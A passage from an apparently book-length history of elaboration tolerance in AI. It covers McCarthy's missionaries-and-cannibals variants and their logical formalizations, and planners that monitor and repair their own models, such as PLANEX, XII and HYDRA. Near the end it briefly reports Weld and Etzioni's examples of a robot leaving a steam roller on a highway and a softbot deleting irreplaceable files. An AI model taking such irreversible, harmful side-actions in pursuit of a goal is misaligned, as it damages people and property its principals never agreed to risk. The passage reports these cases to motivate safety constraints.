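People handle the variants easily, in the sense that they agree on what the changed problem is and on whether a proposed solution works. The changes differ a good deal in what they ask of a logical theory. These are the main kinds:

| Kind of elaboration | Example at the river | What a logical theory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant facts | Everybody has a hat, and people may swap hats | The old plan and its proof still stand |
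| New preconditions, effects, actions or objects | Rowing takes oars | New sentences, if the old rules allow exceptions |
| A changed parameter | There are four of each | A new number wherever the old one occurs |
| A fixed property that becomes changeable | A cannibal turns into a missionary | A reference to the situation in every sentence about the property |
| One thing split into two | Some cannibals are strong and some weak | Two terms in place of one |
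| More detail | Crossing involves rowing, and perhaps bailing | A relation between an event and its parts |
| Simultaneous actions | Somebody bails while somebody rows | A way to express two actions at once |

McCarthy calls adding sentences the simplest kind of elaboration. Changing a parameter comes next, and giving a predicate a new argument is a larger change. These differences are hard to see in English, where nearly every elaboration is one more sentence. A person told that there are now four missionaries and four cannibals takes this as a correction, but in ordinary logic "there are four missionaries" contradicts "there are three".

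The second row of the table is the qualification problem, and McCarthy makes tolerance of added preconditions a criterion for a good solution to it. He thought existing formalisms met this criterion, provided that the new sentences were added before nonmonotonic reasoning began. The criterion therefore applies to people who improve a theory between runs, but not to an agent that discovers the missing oars halfway through a plan.

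### Three numbers that fix everything

Saul Amarel's state triples are the easiest version of the puzzle to solve. McCarthy writes them out in set theory, roughly like this:

```
State:    (m, c, b)   m missionaries, c cannibals, b boats on the starting bank
                      m and c from 0 to 3, b either 0 or 1
Start:    (3, 3, 1)         Goal:  (0, 0, 0)
Loads:    (1,0)  (2,0)  (0,1)  (0,2)  (1,1)
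Result of load (i, j):
          (m − i, c − j, 0)  if b = 1,      (m + i, c + j, 1)  if b = 0
Allowed:  fine(m, c) and fine(3 − m, 3 − c)
          where fine(m, c) means  m = 0 or m ≥ c

Solution: 331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000
```

In the first crossing two cannibals leave, which changes the state from 331 to 310. One of them brings the boat back, which gives 321, and the solution continues this way for eleven crossings in all. Of the 32 triples, twelve are forbidden because cannibals outnumber missionaries on one of the banks, and four more are allowed but unreachable (McCarthy says two). Only sixteen states remain, so the search is small.

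Every line above is a definition, and McCarthy points out that none states a fact about rivers, people or boats. But he blames the encoding's lack of tolerance largely on its axioms fixing the set of possible states. A sentence about oars would refer to nothing in the theory, which contains no boat that could lack them. A bridge would need moves that leave b unchanged, but each move in the definition carries the boat to the other side. If there are four missionaries and four cannibals, the modeller has to find and replace every 3.

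The expression 3 − m also contains part of the solution, namely that missionaries are neither created nor destroyed. One of McCarthy's variants breaks this law by letting three missionaries convert a cannibal who is alone with them. This can happen right after the first crossing, in state 310, when one cannibal remains on the starting bank with the three missionaries. If they convert him, that bank has four missionaries, which no triple in the encoding can represent, and 3 − m gives minus one missionary on the far bank.

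### A crossing that allows exceptions

McCarthy's alternative uses the abnormality predicate in the situation calculus. With g for any group of people and x and y for the two banks, his main axioms amount to this:

```
1.  ¬Ab(aspect1(g,x,y,s))  →  people(x, result(cross(g,x,y), s)) = people(x,s) minus g
                            ∧ people(y, result(cross(g,x,y), s)) = people(y,s) plus g
2.  somebody in g is not at x in s              →  Ab(aspect1(g,x,y,s))
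3.  Crossable(g,x,y,s) ∧ ¬Ab(aspect2(g,x,y,s))  →  ¬Ab(aspect1(g,x,y,s))
4.  Crossable(g,x,y,s)                          →  g has one or two members
```

Unless something is abnormal, a group that crosses the river leaves one bank and joins the people on the other, and everyone else stays put. McCarthy's 1972 draft had got this wrong. A reasoner that minimizes abnormality (Ab) assumes that a crossing works unless some fact prevents it. McCarthy knew that plain minimization would run into the Yale shooting problem, so he relied on Shoham's preference for late abnormalities, which is enough for predicting forward but does not allow premises about the future.

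The axioms are still unfinished, as McCarthy says of the whole formalization. Axiom 4 should express that the boat holds two, but no axiom makes a crossing abnormal for a group that isn't crossable. With Ab minimized, all six people therefore get across in one trip. Nor does any axiom mention where the boat is. Two further sentences close these gaps:

```
5.  ¬Crossable(g,x,y,s)        →  Ab(aspect1(g,x,y,s))
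6.  the boat is not at x in s  →  Ab(aspect1(g,x,y,s))
```

The modeller also has to state that a crossing moves the boat. All of these repairs are additions that leave axioms 1 to 4 unchanged, which is a point in favor of how McCarthy wrote axiom 1.

**An oar on each bank.** One person can row with a single oar, but a boat with two people needs both. One more sentence expresses this:

```
7.  g has more members than there are oars in the boat in s  →  Ab(aspect1(g,x,y,s))
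```

The modeller adds facts about where the oars are and an action for putting an oar in the boat. A cannibal can then row over alone, fetch the second oar and come back, after which the original eleven crossings work, making thirteen in all. With a STRIPS operator or one of Reiter's double-arrow sentences, the modeller would have to rewrite it, but here adding to the theory is enough. McCarthy still found the sentence a bit ad hoc.

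Suppose only one missionary and one cannibal can row. We can again handle this by adding a sentence, "if nobody in g can row, the crossing is abnormal", and a statement of how many rowers there are. This works because the theory represents a group as a set of individuals, whereas the triples record only numbers.

McCarthy says that the puzzle remains solvable, but the old plan fails. At the fourth crossing the cannibal who can row brings the boat back, and he is still on the starting bank at the eighth, when some cannibal has to row back alone from the far side. The remedy is to exchange him for another cannibal halfway through, which takes two extra crossings:

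```
331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000
```

The triples 110 and 221 each occur twice, with different cannibals on the far bank. A program that searches over triples and never revisits one would report that the puzzle has no solution. Adding a test for rowers to such a program wouldn't be enough, because the triples don't record which cannibal is where.

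Adding a bridge is easy because it takes only a new action with its own effects, and the boat can stay in the theory. If two people can use the bridge at once, any number of pairs can cross, one missionary with one cannibal each time, since nobody has to return as someone must with the boat. The assumption that there is no bridge was only a default, so it doesn't have to be explicitly retracted.

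Adding a sentence to the theory cannot make the boat hold three people. The obvious sentence to add, "a crossable group has one, two or three members", already follows from axiom 4, so the boat still holds two. Somebody has to replace axiom 4.

McCarthy also got the answer to this variant wrong at first. He wrote that with a boat for three, four pairs could cross but not five. In September 2003 he added a note that Joohyung Lee, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, had shown that five can. One solution takes eleven crossings and is easy to check by hand:

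```
551 → 520 → 531 → 510 → 521 → 220 → 331 → 030 → 041 → 010 → 021 → 000
```

People may agree about whether a proposed solution works and still be wrong about whether one exists.

One of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. McCarthy first changes axiom 4 so that the limit of two doesn't count him, but rejects this as "education by brain surgery" because making the change requires knowing the exact wording of the old sentence. He then offers an addition, "if a group is crossable, so is that group together with Jesus", and objects only that it seems a cheat because it doesn't mention walking on water.

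A worse fault is that the addition conflicts with the capacity limit. If two cannibals were crossable, they would also be crossable together with Jesus, but axiom 4 forbids three people. So with the addition, which should have made crossing easier, the theory implies that no two people can take the boat unless Jesus is one of them, and the original solution fails at the first crossing. Axiom 1 accepts exceptions because McCarthy wrote "unless abnormal" into it, but axiom 4 has no such clause, so making an exception to it requires editing it.

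If the boat leaks, somebody has to bail while somebody else rows. A modeller might want to add the sentence "crossing without bailing is abnormal", but result(a, s) has room for only one action, so the theory cannot express that two happen together. The modeller can introduce compound actions, such as rowing-and-bailing, or use the predicate Occurs, with which McCarthy had described events that happen in a situation. Either way, the modeller has to change the language before adding the sentence. If the theory already had compound actions, adding one sentence would be enough.

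In McCarthy's axioms, who is a missionary doesn't depend on the situation. To let a cannibal be converted, the modeller therefore has to add a situation to every sentence that mentions missionaries or cannibals, including the one about when people get eaten. This is brain surgery, because it changes existing sentences instead of only adding new ones. McCarthy notes that a logic that treats missionaries and cannibals as separate types of object would be worse, because it would build the intolerance into the language itself. He considered making every property depend on the situation from the start, but suspected that this would lead to an infinite regress, though he couldn't formulate it.

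### The thief in the boat

In another variant, a cannibal alone in the boat steals it with probability 1/10. McCarthy wants the program to infer that the plan succeeds with probability 0.9, although he notes that cannibals have to be alone in the boat several times. In the printed solution this happens on the second, fourth, eighth and tenth crossings. If the trips are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66.

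McCarthy mentions a second reading, in which each cannibal either is a thief, who always steals the boat when he is alone in it, or is not. The probability then depends on how many different cannibals row alone. At least two must, because the one who rows back on the fourth crossing is still on the starting bank when another has to row back on the eighth, just as in the variant with few rowers. The probability is therefore at most 0.81, compared with 0.9 if one cannibal could make all four solo trips.

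A safer plan also takes eleven crossings. A missionary and a cannibal cross first, the missionary brings the boat back, and a missionary also rows back on the tenth crossing. A cannibal is then alone in the boat only twice, and it must be a different cannibal each time, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.81 on either reading. McCarthy asks only for the probability that a given plan works. But a traveler who heard about the thief would want a different plan, so an elaboration can leave every old plan possible and still change which one to choose.

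### The causal calculator and classes of boats

McCarthy's own formalization covers only some of his variants, and he said he did not know how to write one that tolerates most of them. Lifschitz (2000), in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*, took up the puzzle with a working program. The calculator (CCalc) began as part of Norman McCain's 1997 dissertation, according to the Texas Action Group's *The Causal Calculator*. Its logic distinguishes a fact's being true from its being caused, and it allows a history only if everything true in that history has a cause. Facts persist under a general law that whatever was true and still is true needs no other cause. This approach continues the causal repairs that followed the Yale shooting problem.

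Given a number of steps, CCalc translates the question "is there a plan of this length?" into a large formula of yes-or-no variables, and a satisfiability solver searches for values that make the formula true. This can't show that a variant has no solution, since there may be a plan of thirteen steps even if there is none of eleven. McCarthy describes the kind of proof needed, in which one finds a property that the starting situation has and no goal situation has, then shows that every action from a situation with the property either gets somebody eaten or leads to another situation with the property.

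Lifschitz represented missionaries and cannibals by the sizes of groups, not as individuals. He also argued for describing actions by attributes. The theory has an action of moving, and separate statements give the mover and the destination, replacing a fixed expression such as move(robot, block, place), which has exactly three slots. To add a fourth aspect, such as the vehicle, a modeller declares another attribute and can leave the old laws unchanged. This turns one of the more laborious kinds of elaboration, giving an expression another argument, into an ordinary addition.

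In *Automated Reasoning about Actions*, Lee (2005) rebuilt the calculator around a richer language called C+ and formalized six variants: four pairs, a boat for three, conversion, walking on water, the bridge, and a second boat, which was not on McCarthy's list. With two boats, two groups may leave a bank at once, and a law that sets the number of people left after a crossing would give two conflicting answers. Lee therefore lets each action contribute an increase or decrease and has the program add them up. C+ also has causal laws that other laws can override, which serve the same purpose as "unless abnormal". MAD, a later system from the same circle of researchers, lets modellers split a theory into modules and redefine some of a module's terms when importing it.

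The broadest attempt came from Sweden. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, modeled all nineteen variants that McCarthy had listed by then, in a logic with explicit time points. They borrowed their method from programming. A theory consists of classes, such as boats and groups of people, and a subclass inherits the rules of its parent class but may replace them. Each rule carries the condition that no subclass has overridden it:

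```
Boat:       unless overridden, at most two people are aboard
SizeBoat:   a kind of Boat that overrides this limit;
            the number aboard may not exceed the boat's capacity
```

The condition does the same job as ¬Ab, and every rule includes it from the start, even the rule limiting the boat's capacity, which lacked it in McCarthy's axioms. Gustafsson and Kvarnström deliberately fixed the limit at two in the original theory, as a careless modeller might, and then worked around it by declaring a new kind of boat. They report that no variant required them to remove or change any part of the original domain description.

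They kept this record partly by deciding what counts as the domain. The numbers of people and the layout of the banks belong to the problem instance, which they write afresh each time, so changing to four of each leaves the domain unchanged. This is reasonable for solving many river puzzles, but it avoids the variant that ordinary logic most plainly fails to handle. They grant that they haven't captured every aspect of the vaguer variants. In one, the cannibals won't get hungry if the strongest missionary rows fast enough, but in their version the cannibals become hungry as soon as he is out of the boat.

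Their choice of representation makes some variants easy to add and others hard. Like Lifschitz, they start with groups that have a size but no named members. Conversion, which required brain surgery on McCarthy's theory, is then an addition, because group sizes already change and a convert only makes one group smaller and another larger. The variant in which everyone owns a different hat is trivial in McCarthy's version, but here it needs people who can own things, so they had to add individuals and tie each one to a group. They admit that the result is more complex than a theory that had begun with individuals. For the variant in which a cannibal may steal the boat, they multiply a running probability by 0.9 whenever a cannibal is alone in it. For the plan they print, this gives 0.66, not McCarthy's 0.9.

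Gustafsson and Kvarnström's work succeeds by the standard they set themselves, but McCarthy's goal, a formalism as tolerant as English together with the background knowledge of its speakers, is a long way off. To include the oars, someone had to define a class of oars, place two of them, and write a rule that the number of people aboard may not exceed the number of oars. A reader who knows what oars are understands all this from the English sentence.

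### Answer sets and abstraction

Answer set programming, which grew out of logic programming, deals with one nuisance that circumscription left behind. In it, the theory of the leaking boat looks like this:

```
usable(B)     if  boat(B) and not abnormal(B)
abnormal(B)   if  leaks(B)
boat(b)
```

Here "not" means that nothing in the program supports the fact. An answer set is a collection of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts they support. The only answer set for these lines is {boat(b), usable(b)}. If the modeller adds leaks(b), the answer set becomes {boat(b), leaks(b), abnormal(b)}, and the boat is no longer usable. To allow for a cracked rowlock, he adds the rule "abnormal(B) if cracked_rowlock(B)". Under circumscription he would also have to keep a list of varying predicates up to date, but here he doesn't, because a crack that no rule supports counts as false.

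The same principle makes the program brittle in another way. Suppose the rower learns that boat b failed, but not why, and adds the requirement that usable(b) be false. No rule supports abnormal(b), so the program has no answer set. The circumscribed theory, given the same report, implied that something was wrong with the boat. A modeller can prevent this by adding "and not known to be unusable" to the first rule, but must either do so before the failure or edit the rule afterwards.

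In *Sets in Logic Programming and Principles of Language Design*, Gelfond (2024) applies McCarthy's demand to programming languages as well as to programs. He asks that a language be open to new constructs without substantial changes in its syntax and semantics. The causal calculator would have benefited from this property, since Lee had to redesign its language before he could state some of the additions he wanted.

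*Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* uses an interactive theorem prover to mechanize two well-known representations of the puzzle and relate them by abstraction. An abstraction drops details from a theory to make a solution easier to find, and a reasoner can then use that solution as a guide in the full theory. McCarthy's old notes on the puzzle give a simple example. With named people there are 128 states, since each of six people and the boat can be on either bank, and forgetting the names leaves the 32 triples. A plan found using the triples works for any assignment of names as long as the people in each group are interchangeable. If only two people can row, the people in each group are no longer interchangeable, and the planner has to use the 128 states again.

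### Can anyone measure tolerance?

All these systems handle some variants gracefully, but a list of variants allows only a rough comparison. Eyal Amir and Aarati Parmar looked for a formal account of elaboration tolerance. Amir considered which axioms must be added to or deleted from a theory to get the desired one. On this view, McCarthy's crossing theory does well on the oars, which require no deletion, and less well on the boat for three, which requires one.

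Any such count depends on how somebody has divided the theory into sentences. If a modeller joins all the axioms into one long sentence with "and", the theory implies exactly what it did before, yet every deletion now deletes everything. An example by Tom Costello, which McCarthy reports, shows that the trouble goes deeper than counting:

```
                 Version A                     Version B
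Stated           three of each;                three of each;
                 the boat holds two            the boat holds one fewer than

the number of missionaries
Implied          the boat holds two            the boat holds two
Make it four     the boat still holds two:     the boat now holds three:
of each          no solution                   solvable
```

The two versions have the same logical consequences before the change, but the change makes one puzzle impossible and leaves the other solvable. McCarthy concludes that translating the English into logic and keeping only what follows from it can lose the information that determines the effect of an elaboration. A measure of elaboration tolerance therefore cannot depend only on what a theory implies. It would also have to take into account how the theory is written and which changes people are likely to make, and McCarthy had said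 in 1988 that nobody could decide the likely changes in advance.

This also separates elaboration tolerance from belief revision, the study of how to restore consistency when a new belief conflicts with old ones. McCarthy thought the two had much in common but worked in opposite directions. In belief revision, one studies the effect of adding or removing a given sentence, whereas in elaboration tolerance one starts with the desired effect and looks for what to add or change to get it, possibly including the vocabulary.

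McCarthy wrote that researchers whose approaches to artificial intelligence weren't based on logic would also have to face the problem, and that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". Researchers have since used his variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to test language models. *LLM+AL* (2025) reports a faulty rule for the variant about walking on water. The rule forbade cannibals to outnumber missionaries in the boat even when no missionary was aboard.

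## 1972–2023: planners that expect their model to be wrong

In 1972, while McCarthy was drafting his logical version of the missionaries puzzle, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute already had a robot, Shakey, whose plans went wrong. It was a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar, touch sensors and a television camera, and it pushed boxes from room to room, controlled by a computer over a radio link. One program, STRIPS, made its plans. A second, PLANEX, checked the world between steps and called for a new plan when the old one no longer fitted. The engineers did not try to list every obstacle or find a rule of inference that would justify assuming there were none.

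Replanning after every step would have removed most of the difficulties, but planning was slow. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports that STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-step plan and more than twelve minutes to find a seven-step plan. PLANEX therefore had to use its existing plan as much as possible.

### Which conditions must still hold

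To make a plan, STRIPS proves that the preconditions of each action will hold when its turn comes. These proofs show which facts each step uses and which earlier step supplied them. From them PLANEX works out, for every point in the plan, the set of facts that must be true there if the remaining steps are to reach the goal. This set is called a kernel. The computation runs backward. The last kernel contains the facts that prove the goal. The kernel before any action contains the facts that prove its preconditions, together with everything in the following kernel that the action does not itself add. For the plan of fetching the oars, walking to the bank and rowing across, this gives:

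```
K1  before PickUpOars:  At(Rower,Shed)  At(Oars,Shed)  Path(Shed,NearBank)
                        At(Boat,NearBank)  Across(NearBank,FarBank)
K2  before Walk:        At(Rower,Shed)  Has(Rower,Oars)  Path(Shed,NearBank)
                        At(Boat,NearBank)  Across(NearBank,FarBank)
K3  before Row:         At(Rower,NearBank)  Has(Rower,Oars)
                        At(Boat,NearBank)  Across(NearBank,FarBank)
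K4  finished:           At(Rower,FarBank)
```

Before each step, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and carries out the action that follows the first true one it finds. If a friend drives the rower and his oars to the bank, K3 is true and PLANEX skips the walk. If the wind blows him back to where he started, K3 is true again and he rows a second time. If somebody has taken the boat, no kernel is true, and PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal. One or two steps often make a kernel true, and the old plan can then continue.

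Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, worked through a longer scenario that he expected the robot to handle. The task is to push three boxes together, but the robot's model contains three mistakes: one box is not where the model puts it, another is missing from the model, and a door that the model shows as open is closed. The robot first bumps into the missing box. It backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to the model, and PLANEX tries the same action again by another route. The robot then finds nothing where the misplaced box should be, takes another picture and corrects the position. That box is already next to its neighbor, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing the two together. At the closed door, no kernel is true any longer, so STRIPS finds a way around through another room.

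Fikes and colleagues report an actual run in which the robot found a box blocking the door to its target room. PLANEX was using a generalized plan, with variables in place of the names of particular rooms and doors, so it could put a different room into the plan and send the robot round without calling STRIPS. The method still has uses. A blog post that borrows the title of the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, advertises an AAAI 2026 paper in which two of the earlier paper's ideas, generalizing plans and reasoning backward from the goal, produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

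The robot dealt with all of these surprises, although none was on a list of obstacles, because the model already had terms for boxes, positions and doors that the camera and the motion programs could use to record what they found. The model has no term for a cracked rowlock. When the rower pulls at the oars, the boat stays at the near bank. He is still there with the oars in his hands and the boat beside him, so K3 is true and PLANEX selects rowing again. He fails again, and K3 is still true. The 1971 algorithm sets no limit on repetitions, and nothing he can record in the model's vocabulary would make K3 false.

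Fikes and colleagues anticipated this case. At the end of their paper, they consider a robot that notices an action consistently failing to bring about a fact that its operator is supposed to add. They name three remedies: dropping the fact from the add list, narrowing the preconditions to the cases in which the action works, or changing the robot's routine so that it matches the operator's description. They offer no algorithm for any of them. They add that the problem arises only with real robots, not with simulated ones. McCarthy and Hayes had found it through theoretical work three years earlier, but the remark is right about simulators, where the programmer puts in every obstacle.

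### Closing the world one directory at a time

An agent that checks the world has to decide what to conclude when it looks for a fact and does not find it. Reiter's closed-world and open-world assumptions each apply to a whole database. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner that assumes a closed world in some places and an open world in others. XII controlled a "softbot", a software robot that worked by typing UNIX commands.

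The command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory. An agent that runs it in the directory /tex and sees paper.tex and proofs.tex learns that these two files are there, and also that no others are. It cannot write down the second piece of knowledge file by file, since there are infinitely many names a file might have. XII therefore keeps a second database of patterns about which its information is complete, which the paper calls local closed-world information:

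```
Is P true?
   P is among the stored facts                      →  the stored answer
   P is not, but a stored pattern covers facts like P →  false
   neither                                          →  unknown
```

A rower who has searched the shed can store the pattern "x is in the shed". He may then conclude that there is no canoe in the shed, but he still doesn't know whether there is one at the bank.

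The patterns let XII plan for goals that cover every object of a kind. To print every file in a directory, it first obtains a complete listing and then plans to print each file on it. XII also uses the patterns to decide when to stop looking for information. If a softbot wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80 and has a complete record of the airline's flights, it doesn't need to call any travel agents. Without that record, it would have to call every agent in every telephone directory.

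The agent can also lose such knowledge. Compressing a file changes its length to an unknown value, so the agent no longer knows the lengths of all the files in the directory. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same effect, though XII can protect its knowledge by measuring the file. Moving a file out doesn't affect this knowledge. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni 1997) covers the inferences and updates in detail. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze 2006) presents a representation that keeps the reasoning sound, complete and tractable even when the set of all objects is unknown or infinite.

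The qualification problem returns in XII's description of the `ls` command, which has four preconditions: a certain command shell is running, the directory is the current one, it is readable, and the agent knows its path. The conclusion that there are no other files depends on these four, but it is easy to think of more preconditions. Golden and colleagues assume that the agent's information is correct and that nobody else changes the files faster than the softbot works, though the softbot relaxed this slightly by giving its beliefs an expiry time. A complete inventory also covers only the pattern it is about, so the rower can know everything that is in the shed without knowing anything about the rowlock.

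### Preconditions that an action may have

A modeller who suspects that an action has further conditions can mark them as possible in the model. In 2002 Andrew Garland and Neal Lesh studied plans whose actions have "possible" preconditions and effects as well as certain ones, and Tuan Nguyen, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati published a journal-length treatment in 2017. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) gives the definitions. Each possible precondition or effect is either real or not, so K of them give 2^K complete models, which together form the completion set. The modeller may assign each possibility a weight; the default is 1/2. A good plan works in completions with a large total weight.

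Suppose that there is rainwater in the boat. The modeller isn't sure whether rowing needs a dry boat, and he also isn't sure whether the rower, if he bails with the oars in his hands, will let go of them and lose them. Row thus has a possible precondition, Dry(Boat), and Bail has a possible delete effect, Has(Rower, Oars). That makes four completions. Three plans fare as follows:

```
Does rowing need a dry boat?        no      yes     no      yes
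Does bailing lose the oars?         no      no      yes     yes     weight

Fetch the oars, row                 works   fails   works   fails   1/2
Fetch the oars, bail, row           works   works   fails   fails   1/2
Bail, fetch the oars, row           works   works   works   works   1
```

The last plan requires an extra walk to the bank and back, and it works whatever the truth is. Neither circumscription nor PLANEX could have found it on that basis. A planner using circumscription would assume that rowing has no further precondition and send the rower straight off, and PLANEX would respond only after he failed. This planner takes a doubt into account before anything goes wrong, and it can calculate how much weight to give it.

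But the weight of 1 covers only the four models that the modeller wrote, in effect, by listing two doubts. Rowing doesn't need a sound rowlock in any of them, so if the rowlock is cracked, the plan with weight 1 fails like the others. The modeller has to list the possible conditions just as the certain ones had to be listed, and the list is now longer because it includes conditions that somebody merely suspects. Each doubt also doubles the number of models to consider. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) uses the same kind of model to work out what another agent is trying to do. A small example in that paper has two possible preconditions and three possible effects, which give 32 completions, and thirty doubts would give more than a billion.

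A program can draw up the list of suspected conditions from examples, instead of relying on the modeller. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses examples to build a set of weighted candidate models, then looks for the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal across all of them. It translates this into the standard problem of finding the plan most likely to succeed without any sensing along the way, with one extra proposition for each candidate model. A condition that made no difference in any example stays off the list. Examples collected on a calm river with new boats, for instance, would not include cracked rowlocks.

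### Paying for surprises

At the end of the 2010s the American defense research agency DARPA began to fund work on situations that an agent's designers had not foreseen, through a program called SAIL-ON (Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Novelty meant anything that breaks an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the program was to find principles for measuring and describing novelty, build systems that act well in spite of it, and test them in several domains. The participants sorted novelties into eight levels (objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events) and graded each as easy, medium or hard to detect and to cope with.

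On the river, a sandbank would be a new object, a thief a new agent and a flood a new event. Like McCarthy's kinds of elaboration, these types can be named without knowing the instances, which is their advantage over a list of obstacles. McCarthy asked what a person must add to a theory after hearing of a change, whereas a SAIL-ON agent is not told what will change or when, and must detect the change, characterize it and adjust. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) mapped the types of novelty to military settings so that they could test the program's agents there. They were as worried about learned models as about engineered ones, since an operational environment is likely to present challenges that neither the training data nor the engineers covered.

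Pat Langley named the problem open-world learning. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020) he called for agents that respond to sudden, long-term changes in their environment, and argued that researchers had studied each of the required abilities but had not combined them in one system. His examples in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) concern a drone over the Amazon rainforest. A spider's web tangles one of its rotors, a large bird attacks it, an updraft pulls it off course, fog blinds it, or humidity causes intermittent shorts in its camera controller. These cases resemble McCarthy's 1977 example of a hawk. McCarthy concluded from such cases that a program must be able to assume that nothing of the kind is happening, whereas Langley concludes that the drone should realize when its expertise is out of date and adapt quickly enough to finish its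 mission.

### HYDRA and the repair of models

HYDRA, an agent architecture from the same years, does roughly what the 1972 paper described without giving an algorithm. Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that plans with an explicit model made of separate components, in a language that allows continuous quantities such as speed and position as well as yes-or-no facts. While it acts, the agent compares what happens with what the model predicts. When they differ, it looks for a change to the model that would have predicted what it saw, using methods from the automated diagnosis of faulty machines and a heuristic search over possible changes. Then it plans again with the changed model. Mohan (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, reports observations from agents built this way for three test problems: a harder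 version of the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, the AI competition game Science Birds, and making a pogo stick in Minecraft.

The river can show the cycle in small. The model says that the rower covers 50 meters a minute and that there is no headwind. After one minute he is 20 meters out:

```
Model:               rowing speed 50,  headwind 0      (meters per minute)
Prediction:          50 m from the bank after one minute
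Observation:         20 m
Changes that fit:    rowing speed 20,  headwind 0
                     rowing speed 50,  headwind 30
                     rowing speed 40,  headwind 20,  and so on
```

With any of these changes, the planner calculates that a river 200 meters wide takes ten minutes to cross, not four. If the bridge is seven minutes away, the next traveler should walk to it.

This conclusion holds even though the cause is a cracked rowlock and the model has no term for rowlocks, because an incorrect repair to the model can still produce a correct prediction. Prediction error does better here than the abnormality predicate, which could only mark the boat as abnormal and could not predict how long the crossing would take. It also does better than PLANEX, because the rower's repeated failure now changes the model he plans with.

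The choice of repair matters as soon as he turns round. If his rowing is slow, he will do 20 meters a minute on the way back, but if there is a headwind of 30, it will be behind him and he will do 80, so one more crossing settles the question. Before that, a person would ask whether the other boats on the river are slow too, a step that circumscription did not allow when one boat after another failed. A model with a separate speed for each boat can represent the answer, but someone has to build it that way, and in general the search can consider only changes that its designers allowed for.

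Logicians also described a diagnostic agent, in *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*. The agent operates a physical device, notices when the device does not behave as expected, and tests and repairs its components. These tasks all reduce to computing answer sets of a logic program. The method assumes that the agent's observations are correct and that the possible states and actions form a known diagram, so every explanation the agent can find is a path through that diagram.

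### Is a repair an elaboration?

A repaired model and an elaborated theory both contain something about the world that the original left out, but they come about in nearly opposite ways. In McCarthy's style, somebody tells the program that boats with cracked rowlocks are slow, and the old rule still applies to all other boats. In the style of HYDRA, the program finds out by itself that something is slow and replaces the number 50 in its model with 20. This is what McCarthy called brain surgery, but the program performs it on itself, which at least removes his complaint that a person must study the program before changing it.

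The repair does not record the reason for the change. Once the rowlock is mended, the elaborated theory yields 50 again as soon as someone states that the rowlock is sound, but the repaired model goes on predicting 20 until a new prediction error starts another search. An elaboration also carries over to other boats, tasks and programs because it is a statement about rowlocks, whereas 20 is only the value that made one model fit. But the repair did not require anyone to know about rowlocks or be there to say anything, while McCarthy's examples of elaboration all begin after someone has noticed what sentence to add.

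HYDRA has been tested in games and simulators, where the surprises are ones that an experimenter thought of and a programmer could build. These tests are a fair measure of whether it can repair its model, but weaker evidence that it can handle an open world. Shakey's blocked door was a physical one, though someone had presumably put the box there to block it.

This line of work has continued. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) want an agent to immediately recognize changes in how the world works that affect its task, and to characterize them quickly from a few observations. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) extends the question of novelty to terminal agents, which work through a computer's command line much as the softbot did, and cites HYDRA among its predecessors.

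### Plans that succeed and do harm

Most of these systems begin to treat their model as possibly wrong when the plan runs into a problem. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) builds this into its definition of a novelty, which consists of new entities, states, operators and predicates that lead to an "execution impasse", where the agent can still make a plan but fails to carry it out.

A missing precondition usually does lead to an impasse, but a missing effect often doesn't. Suppose the boat tears a fishing net stretched below the surface of the river, an effect that Row's delete list doesn't include. When the rower reaches the far bank, K4 is true, so PLANEX stops, and the plan has succeeded by every test the model allows.

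PLANEX can detect some effects that are missing from its model. If rowing also soaked the rower's matches, and the plan went on to light a fire, the kernel before that step would be false and he would replan. Kernels contain only what the rest of the plan needs, and Fikes and colleagues designed their table to separate an operator's "important effects" from its side effects for that purpose. PLANEX therefore cannot notice damage to anything the plan doesn't use. An agent that compared all its predictions with all its observations could notice a torn net even if it had no plans for the net, provided its model included nets and it had a way of seeing them under water.

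The logical tradition had named its problems in a way that made this easy to overlook. The qualification problem covers only what stops an action from working, and the ramification problem only those indirect effects that follow from laws the modeller has already stated. As for the frame problem, the better one solves it, the worse a missing effect becomes. Here is a sentence of Reiter's type for the net:

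```
whole(Net, result(a,s))  ↔  whole(Net, s) ∧ a ≠ cut(Net)
```

It follows in ordinary logic, without any default, that the net is whole after the crossing. If the list of preconditions is incomplete, the theory can wrongly predict that the crossing will succeed, but the rower will soon discover the error. He has no reason to look for an error caused by an incomplete list of effects, because the theory proves that he has done no damage.

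The engineers were among the first to ask what a plan does besides reaching its goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, start from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Their robot fills a pothole, as instructed, and leaves a steam roller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Their softbot frees space on a disk by deleting files that nobody can replace. To prevent this they give the planner two kinds of constraint:

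```
dont-disturb(C):  whatever instance of C is true at the start
                  is true after every step of the plan
restore(C):       whatever instance of C is true at the start
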